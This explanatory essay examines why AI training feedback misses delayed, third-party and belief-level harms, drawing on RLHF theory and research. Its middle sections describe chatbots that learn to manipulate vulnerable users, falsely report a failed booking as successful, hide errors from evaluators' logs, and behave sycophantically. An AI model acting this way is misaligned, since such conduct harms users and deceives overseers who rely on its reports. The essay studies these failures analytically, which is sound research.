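# AI harms that training feedback does not record: delayed effects and effects through people's beliefs and moods

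## What a reward signal records and what it leaves out

Chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or products a person sees next, learn much of their behaviour from feedback. The companies behind them collect ratings, clicks and other reactions, turn these into a number called the reward signal, and adjust the system to raise that number. The feedback usually comes from the person using the system or from a paid rater, during the interaction or soon after it. It does not record harms that appear later, fall on somebody else, or consist of a change in what the user believes, so a system can score well on everything its developer measures while leaving people worse off.

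Take an invented case. A user describes a long quarrel with a sibling and asks a chatbot whether to confront them. The answer is that the user is right and the sibling has behaved badly. The user clicks thumbs-up. Three days later the user confronts the sibling, the talk goes badly, and after four months the two no longer speak. Suppose also that a more doubtful answer would have led the user to let the matter rest, so that the answer really did make the difference. (Real cases seldom come with that assurance.)

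### From ratings to a trained chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further on human judgments of its answers, a stage called preference training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps.

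To create a reward signal, the model first writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks the better one. Casper and colleagues write this judgment as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the text the human sees, and ε is random error.

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers next fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what rating an answer would get. It gives each answer a score r, and developers adjust it so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. A common formula puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%.

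The next step is the policy update ("policy" is the field's word for the system in training). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the chatbot's internal parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the original model. The formula y = f(H, x, ε) has no term for the sibling or the following week.

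Commercial systems mix several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and says the weight given to each shapes the resulting model. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, affirming users beyond what the evidence warranted, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company thought the thumbs data had probably contributed, along with other changes. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers now also train on synthetic examples that follow a written specification, but human feedback remains central (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, 2026).

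*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on an answer. About 0.1% of messages get one. The team built a million training examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the answer, and a label for heart or no heart. The examples include nothing that happened after the answer except whether the user left a heart. The team trained a reward model to predict the label, then trained a chatbot on that prediction together with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

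The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention, meaning that a user is still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot. An increase of ten percentage points in hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. This check therefore covers two weeks at most, and it measures return visits, which may well be more frequent when a person is in the middle of a family rupture.

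User clicks also have odder gaps. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in live use, reports that people often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted instead to the concrete answer at the end. In the sibling conversation, the user would probably leave a reply asking what the sibling had said last time unrated and click on the verdict. The developers judged these signals unsuitable for direct optimisation and kept them as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

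### Engagement as the signal

A recommender relies more on users' behaviour than on their opinions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives a general form in which a scoring function s(u, i, c) estimates how likely user u is to click, like, buy or watch item i in context c, such as the time of day or the device. The system learns this function from logs of past interactions, scores a large pool of items and puts the highest-scoring items first.

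The social network X has published large parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version fills a timeline. It gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each. A weighted sum of those probabilities gives the post's base score. The release left out the weights in use, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

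Other releases do give weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. A post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like therefore scored 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32 from those two reactions. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply to 5.0, which would reduce the same post's total to 0.15. Training here only makes the predictions accurate, and the ranking step favours high engagement. The weighted score still acts as a reward signal, because the system as a whole pushes it up.

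Companies do change what they measure. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes YouTube's move, around 2011–2012, from click-through rate to watch time and session length. On one account, clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and watch time was better evidence that viewers found a video worth finishing. The new measures covered a whole viewing session instead of a single click. People still disagree about whether watch time tracks what viewers value afterwards.

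*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) questions the assumption behind such signals that behaviour is a good guide to what people want. Much online behaviour is quick and emotional. If the user in the sibling case spends an evening watching videos about cutting off "toxic" relatives, the platform records every minute watched but nothing about the confrontation.

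### The observation window

The observation window is the stretch of time, and the set of people and facts, that can affect the reward signal. Its limit in time is the easiest part to write down. Let s(t) be the score that the system receives at time t, and w(t) how well things go for the user at that time. Training pushes up

R = s(0) + s(1) + … + s(k)

while the user's welfare is

W = w(0) + … + w(k) + w(k+1) + … + w(k+N).

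The division at k comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The user talks with the AI until k, then acts on what it wrote from k to k+N, where N is long enough for the consequences to arrive. The paper's own measure of benefit counts only the second period and gives later moments less weight. Measured in days, the sibling conversation has k = 0 and needs an N of about 120. Training raises the later terms of W only to the extent that they correlate with the scores.

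R still partly reflects those later terms, because the user's rating includes a forecast, in this case that the confrontation will ease the tension. Liang and colleagues define this forecast as the benefit the user expects, given what the user believes after the conversation. The AI's answer has just shaped that belief, so an answer that makes the user too hopeful about the confrontation earns a better rating without making the confrontation go any better.

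A reward signal can also leave out information for reasons other than timing. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robot hand's attempts to grasp an object from flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, because the raters could not tell this from moving towards it. The images did not show depth, and waiting longer would not have helped. Similarly, whoever rates the sibling conversation does not have the sibling's account.

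### Why a harm falls outside

The most obvious reason is that it comes too late. Four months is well beyond Meta's two-week check, and Sharma and colleagues note that people who regret acting on a chatbot's advice may never go back to report it. Even if they do, the system may have changed by then. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a complaint after four months would probably concern a version the company had already replaced.

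A harm can also be a change in someone's mind that nobody measures. A user might leave a chat thinking of a sibling as a bad person rather than a difficult one. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Answers that risked distorting a user's picture of reality were most often about what other people thought or felt. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average. That makes sense, because people who hold a false belief don't experience it as a fault in the service. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, often expressing regret, were rated well below average, so ratings can record a harm that the user notices and reports in time. However, the ratings are voluntary and cover whole conversations,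 and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

A reward signal can also leave out harm to third parties. The sibling lost the relationship too, but never opened the app. When users in the Claude sample handed moral judgments to the chatbot, they were most often asking about people in their own lives, who supply no ratings. The target of a post that draws many angry replies on X is in a similar position, because the 2023 formula counted each predicted reply in the post's favour, whatever its tone.

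A harm may be too rare or too thinly spread to show in the data. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million daily conversations. If a company compared two versions of a chatbot by their share of thumbs-up ratings, and every affected user of one version switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, that version's share would fall by 0.076 percentage points. With a million ratings for each version, about half of them positive, chance alone produces differences of that size. Averages also hide differences between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Thinly spread effects are even harder to find. If millions of users each became slightly less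 willing to apologise (trials of sycophantic chatbots have measured shifts of this sort), no single rating would show it.

In the sibling case the feedback catches the start of the chain and little else.

| Link in the chain | When | Did any signal record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the quarrel | Day 0 | In part: the log holds one side of it |
| The answer backs the user | Day 0 | Yes |
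| The user thinks worse of the sibling | Day 0 onward | No |
| The user clicks thumbs-up | Day 0 | Yes, as a success |
| The confrontation | Day 3 | Only if the user returns and describes it |
| The sibling's distress | Day 3 onward | No |
| The user is still active on the chatbot | Days 8–14 | Yes, as a success, if the company tracks retention |
| The two stop speaking | Month 4 | No |

All four reasons often apply together, as they do here, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place. The company could deal with the delay by asking the user again after four months, or by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. But a user who now believes that the sibling was always toxic may report being glad of the advice. The company still wouldn't survey the sibling, and one bad outcome among thousands of positive replies would still look like noise.

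### "Alignment myopia"

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this problem alignment myopia, which they define in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend and in their interests.) They compare near-term benefits with long-term risks in four areas: thinking and learning, social life, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. In social life, for example, AI can give advice and relieve loneliness, but it may also lead people to withdraw, weaken their social skills and distort their sense of responsibility in conflicts. Ratings readily capture the near-term benefits but mostly miss the risks. The researchers argue that training on written principles does not solve this, because it also generally evaluates outputs in isolation.

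They also point to recommender platforms, which moved from clicks towards "long-term value" but mostly measured it as retention or sustained engagement. Both can rise along with compulsive use, so measuring over a longer period helps little if the company measures the wrong thing.

"Myopia" fits delay better than it fits the other three reasons that harms go unrecorded. The sibling's distress began on day 3, and it went unrecorded because it was someone else's rather than because it came late. Denton and colleagues recognise this and ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

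They also caution that the behaviours that training rewards are "not the exclusive drivers" of the risks they list. Some companies market chatbots as companions, employers raise their expectations of output, and people have their own reasons for asking. The user in the sibling case may have wanted permission, and a loyal friend might have given the same answer. Long-run outcomes are also hard to attribute to a particular model behaviour because so much else in a person's life affects them. The paper synthesises other people's studies, many of them about the effects of using AI in general. It makes a good case that ratings miss long-run effects, but a weaker case that training on ratings causes them.

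Effects outside the window can also be good. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one, and that companion chatbots can improve the long-term well-being of people who already have a moderate circle of friends. Ratings may miss these gains just as they miss the losses. In a variation of the sibling case, the chatbot suggests waiting a week and asks how the sibling might describe the quarrel. The user, who wanted a yes, clicks thumbs-down, and the training data records the answer as a failure. The user waits anyway, and four months later the two are on good terms.

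## When training produces a harm it cannot see

In the sibling case, the company's training data does not record the final break. Training on that data can still make such breaks more common by making the replies that lead to them more common. Some other unrecorded harms stay at the same rate however much a company trains, and others become rarer.

The outcome depends on whether harmful replies tend to score higher than harmless ones. Sometimes they do because the harm accompanies something people like. A confident verdict, for example, is pleasant to read but also more likely to send someone into a bad confrontation. In other cases the harm itself helps to raise the score. A reply that makes the user think worse of a sibling will probably please the user more because it does so. A more capable system might avoid the first kind of harm by finding replies that please people without it, but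 greater capability would tend to make the second kind worse.

### The covariance condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the effect for an idealised form of preference training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If training runs to completion, the model gives reply y with probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving reply y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favors reward, and it is larger when the penalty for straying from the original model is weaker. Each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e^β.

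Now let h(y) be the harm to expect from reply y, including harm that arrives months later, and let H be the average of h over the replies the model gives. As β grows, the probability of each reply changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. Average harm therefore changes at the rate

dH/dβ = Σ π(y) · h(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(h, r).

This is the covariance of harm and reward over the replies the model gives at that level of training. It is positive when replies with above-average reward tend to cause above-average harm. This can happen even if the reward contains no information about the harm.

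Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies and starts out equally likely to give either. One gets a reward of 1 and has a 2% chance of causing a lasting family break, and the other gets a reward of 0 and has no such risk. At β = 2, the chatbot gives the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time, and average harm rises from 0.010 to about 0.018. In 10,000 conversations, that is 176 breaks instead of 100. The table compares this case with two variations, one in which both replies have a 1% risk and one in which the risky reply gets the reward of 0.

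| Strength of training (β) | Risky reply scores higher | Risk unrelated to score | Risky reply scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0146 | 0.0100 | 0.0054 |
| 2 | 0.0176 | 0.0100 | 0.0024 |
| 4 | 0.0196 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |

The harm levels off near 0.02 because this idealised training only changes how often the model gives replies it already sometimes gives. If the original model almost never gives the harmful reply, training has very little to amplify.

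The sign of the covariance can also change during training. Suppose half of a model's replies are harmless and always score 1, while the harmful half usually score 0 but one in ten of them scores 5. The harmful replies score lower on average (0.5), so light training (β = 0.2) reduces their share from 50% to 49%. By β = 1 their share is 85%, because the replies that score 5 now make up most of the total. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur, so the result of a check after light training may not hold after heavy training.

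They also measured how often actual reward models favour the wrong reply. For factual questions in which a user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, so larger batches selected more strongly for reward. With larger batches, sycophantic answers became more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the rest. This supports the condition, but the outcome measured was agreement with a factual error, which does not show whether such agreement later hurts anybody.

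According to Shapira and colleagues, the tilt must come from the people who compare the replies. They conjecture that it is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, because that person shares the mistake. Thumbs-up clicks work this way, but their paper does not test the conjecture.

### When the route to reward runs through the person

A positive covariance does not reveal whether a harm merely accompanies the reward or helps to bring it about. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the two with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its reward. Their recommender example has these routes:

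posts shown → clicks

posts shown → user's opinion → clicks

They define an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion roughly as follows. Suppose the opinion changed as it would under a different choice of posts, but the posts themselves stayed the same. If expected clicks would then change under every best policy, the system has an incentive to influence the opinion. This is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision, through the opinion, to the reward. A side effect of the best policy does not count, even if every best policy produces it. "Incentive" here describes how the reward depends on the system's choices and does not imply that the system has intentions.

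In the sibling case, the reply can lead to a thumbs-up by changing how the user sees the sibling. The break in month 4 cannot affect that rating, because the user clicked on day 0. Training on the click can therefore make the break more common only as a side effect. If the company also rewarded return visits on days 8–14, the confrontation on day 3 could increase the reward by leading to extra visits. Lengthening the observation window can thus create an incentive to cause a harm that was previously a side effect.

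Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a path in a diagram does not prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another. A diagram can only rule incentives out. The paper is about reward tampering, in which a system raises its observed reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. One form of tampering is influencing the human feedback that trains a reward function. The paper mentions, as a hypothesis, that social media algorithms may already do something similar by influencing users' emotions to get more likes.

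### A slower loop can bring out a hidden incentive

A system may have an incentive and never act on it because its training procedure cannot pick up the connection between the behaviour and better performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, with recommenders in mind. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by getting better at predicting or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. The researchers call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise performance, hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and revealed if it would learn the behaviour with enough training.

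Their simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now but takes away a full point in the next round, so always defecting scores −0.5 a round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. The designers set the program to maximize only its score in the current round, which means it should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

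They then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. The reward had not changed, but this outer loop selected copies that were doing well partly because of their own earlier moves. A simpler learning method without any outer loop also failed the test in three of five runs. It is therefore harder than it sounds to guarantee that a program considers only immediate reward.

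The team next built a toy news recommender. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and people who got unsuitable articles used the service less. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but also caused faster and larger shifts in users' interests and in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The extra shift appeared only when accuracy exceeded about 60%; weaker recommenders caused less shift with population-based training than without it. The researchers built the simulation so that some shift would happen anyway, and their finding is about how much the choice of training method added.

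Moving each learner from one environment to another, so that it could not benefit from its own influence, worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. These results matter for chatbots because companies have outer loops too. If a developer trains on same-day ratings but chooses between finished versions by two-week retention, it selects for whatever brought people back, including effects that the ratings could not reflect. Krueger and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and a handful of releases a year gives much weaker selection than their experiments did.

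*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) reran the news simulation with an objective that gave the recommender no credit for clicks obtained by changing users' tastes. Removing this incentive slowed the drift in users' tastes but did not stop it, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topic, and repetition alone shifts their interests.

Removing the incentive completely can also be difficult. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that developers usually fit such models to past clicks, which already reflect how people respond to recommendations. On one plausible reading, the recommender would still adapt to its influence on users.

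### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up clicks

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested, in four settings, what happens when a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM) trains directly on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot held conversations of one or two turns. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

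| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Replies that did not mention the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a first risky step, such as smoking | Conversations in which they took the step and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
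| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the original model. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

At first every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which the researchers thought unrealistic for the therapy setting. They repeated the experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such replies. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and behaved properly with the other 98%.

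The covariance condition explains how such a small group could matter. Suppose the 2% give encouragement a score of +1 and everyone else gives it −1. If a chatbot treated all users alike, encouragement would average −0.96, and training would remove it. But the condition applies to each prompt separately, and these prompts included background about the user. When the background indicated that the user was in the 2%, encouragement had the higher expected score. The effect also occurred when the background distinguished these users in other ways, without telling the chatbot that they were gullible.

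Standard tests largely failed to detect the change. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were vulnerable there was no difference. General test questions do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a chatbot can pass them and still treat a few people badly.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked. Second, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead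 began discouraging users from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter seldom removed these conversations, so training kept rewarding the behavior.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the team let a trained chatbot write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being.

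No real people took part, which limits what the experiment can establish. The researchers call the risky-advice setting unrealistic because the harmful choice reliably gave the user a good experience. They argue that their conclusion needs only a small minority of real users to rate harmful advice highly, which seems reasonable given the 2% result. The simulation cannot show how large that minority is or how clearly such people reveal themselves in conversation. The researchers also trained on conversations of up to ten steps, where theory suggests that manipulation should bring more reward. Harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but the longer training was unstable, so this is weak evidence either way.

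### Evaluators who see part of what happened

The user did not penalise the booking chatbot for lying because they could not see that the tool had failed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An evaluator sees part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and bases the rating on both. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, which may differ from what is best.

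In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands, and an evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 whether or not the evaluator learns of it, and that not trying is worth 0. When the evaluator sees no error message, they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. They therefore rate a visible error −5 and a hidden one −0.5. Training will favour hiding errors unless the evaluator becomes much more suspicious of logs without error messages.

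The opposite fault can also occur. If evaluators are too quick to assume that work missing from the log was not done, an assistant may fill the log with detail nobody wants in order to get credit. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They name these faults deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that training on partial views must produce at least one of them whenever the best-looking policy is not truly the best. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs the average value that evaluators would assign to it. Then

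J_obs − J = (average overestimate) − (average underestimate).

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that is actually best, so J_obs − J is larger for it. That requires more overestimation, called deceptive inflation, or less underestimation with lower true value, called overjustification.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators who weigh possibilities consistently, and Lang and colleagues think the second assumption overstates how consistent real people are. Their experiments were small simulations of the installation examples. When they gave the training procedure an exact account of what the evaluator could see and what the evaluator believed, it found the best action in three of four cases. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best action.

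### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said in its first statement that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It later said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Any of these could do harm after the conversation ends.

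OpenAI's account fits the covariance condition fairly well. The company believed that the new thumbs-up signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When training adds up several signals, the covariance of harm with the total is the weighted sum of its covariances with each signal. Suppose the covariance is −0.004 for the main signal and +0.006 for thumbs-up clicks. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is −0.001, and training reduces the harm. With equal weights, it is +0.001, and training increases the harm. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the effect of training even if the signals themselves stay the same. OpenAI did not publish its weights or a version trained without the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed. The company also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past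 conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

The checks before release had much the same gaps as the training signal. The model's results on OpenAI's fixed tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new model, but a trial of this kind measures approval, so it will generally favour a model that has become better at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user response, and later called this the wrong decision.

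Two days after the release, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, and the withdrawal took about a day. The company noticed the change in the model's manner within days, so harm that takes months to develop would not have influenced its decision to withdraw the model. Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

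Later models did better on the new tests. On OpenAI's sycophancy scale, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model, released in August 2025, scored 0.052. In early live use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continued to train the component that chose which model should answer a question on users' preferences, when users switched models, and measured correctness. This is a narrower use of user feedback than training the replies themselves on approval.

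In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and for replies to people in mental distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding version, in which simulated users hold long conversations that change with the model's answers, and a grader checks every reply against company policy. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In another test, which resembles the booking experiment, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to admit that the tool was unavailable.

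These tests cover behaviour that OpenAI did not check for before releasing GPT-4o, and their long conversations can expose problems that single replies do not. But they still grade only what the model writes. A reply can comply with every policy and leave someone with a false picture of a sibling, and a test with a simulated user cannot show whether that would lead to a falling-out.

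## When a changed belief, mood or preference counts as a harm

To decide whether a chatbot's reply harmed someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This looks easy in the sibling case because we are told that an answer that expressed more doubt would have kept the two on speaking terms. It is harder if a friend would have given the same bad advice, or if the user ends up glad to have lost contact with the sibling.

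### Worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition. The baseline is how the person's life would have gone without the event, not how the person was before it. A user whose mood sinks over four months of using a chatbot may still have benefited from it if their mood would otherwise have sunk further.

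It is hard to choose a baseline for judging whether a system harmed someone by changing their mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that comparing people with their starting state treats any large change as harm, even learning something from the news. The alternative is to estimate how they would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean a feed in random order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and people may drift towards extreme views even without a system's influence.

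The account also seems to count some harmless acts as harms. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman only failed to do him a favour. By the same reasoning, almost every chatbot reply is harmful, because a wiser reply would nearly always have left the user better off.

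In other cases, comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened misses a harm. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this comparison, the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this preemption. It is especially likely with advice, because people who want a particular answer often keep asking until somebody gives it.

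Bradley concluded that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it. Others try to repair the account. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that the account mistakenly judges every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant in a given situation.

### Two formal definitions

Richens and colleagues compare an act with a default action, which whoever asks about harm has to specify. Let y be what happened and y* what would have happened under the default action. The harm is then

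h = Σ P(y*) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

U is how good an outcome is for the person, and P(y*) is the probability of each alternative outcome, given what is known about the actual one. The "max" stops gains from cancelling losses. For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a harsh drug cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% survive. But the harsh drug kills a fifth of the half who would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient, while the mild drug's is zero. Reporting only average well-being in a chatbot trial could hide the same difference.

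Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the person's outcome is worse than the default level;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

To test whether something "caused" an outcome in the technical sense used here, one may hold fixed any facts that were actually true and ask whether the alternative would have led to a different outcome. The harm is "strict" if, with no facts held fixed, the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

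To apply both to the sibling case, let U be 1 if the siblings are still speaking after four months and 0 if not. In one version of the case, the chatbot is the user's only adviser. In the other, if the chatbot had expressed doubt, the user would have gone to a friend, who would have urged the same confrontation, with the same result.

| Definition and default | No friend | Friend in reserve |
|---|---|---|
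| Richens: doubtful reply, counting all effects | 1 | 0 |
| Richens: doubtful reply, ignoring any effect on what the friend does | 1 | 1 |
| Richens: a flattering reply, as most chatbots would give | 0 | 0 |
| Beckers: the siblings are speaking | Harm | Harm |
| Beckers: the siblings are not speaking | No harm | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues get "harm" in the friend version because the friend in fact gave no advice. Holding that fixed, a doubtful reply would have prevented the confrontation. Richens and colleagues can reach the same result by excluding the causal path that runs through the friend, but they leave the choice of paths to the person asking. Their definition also handles uncertainty: if a doubtful reply had only a 70% chance of keeping the siblings on speaking terms, the harm in the version without a friend would be 0.7. (Proving what the user would have done is a separate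 problem.)

Each team offers a counterexample to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, Richens and colleagues' definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. In their own example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the second sniper never fired, so it implies that the officer is to blame for a death he could not have prevented.

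For chatbots, the third row of the table is the most worrying, because if the default is whatever chatbots usually do, flattery stops counting as a harm once every company's chatbot flatters its users. A default level of well-being avoids this problem, but somebody must then say what users are entitled to expect. Beckers and colleagues compare this to tipping, where a waiter who gets no tip has a complaint in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects tips. Similarly, a person using an app sold as a counsellor can presumably expect more than someone typing into a search box.

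Whether an action counts as strict harm also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. The swerve injures the passenger, Bob, but the collision would have injured him worse. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing and finds harm but not strict harm. Bob says the car should have alerted him so that he could steer clear, and compared with that alternative, the harm is strict. Similarly, a chatbot company could compare a flattering reply with a refusal to answer, while the user compares it with a reply that asked for the sibling's side.

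### Is a false belief already a harm?

Suppose the user wrongly comes to believe that the sibling is malicious, but never acts on the belief or feels worse. The belief is itself a harm, starting on day 0, if U covers whether people understand their own lives as well as how they feel and what happens to them. If U covers only the last two, the belief is a mediator, a step that may lead to harm later.

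It seems reasonable to count a false belief as a harm in itself only when the person cares about the truth of the matter, and otherwise as a risk. Thinking that a train leaves at 9:05 when it leaves at 9:10 does no harm unless it changes what someone does. A false belief about a sibling is different for someone who wants to know what the sibling is really like, because it frustrates that wish even if they never find out. Low mood is simpler, since nearly every account of well-being counts it as bad in itself, though it can be worth accepting for the sake of something else.

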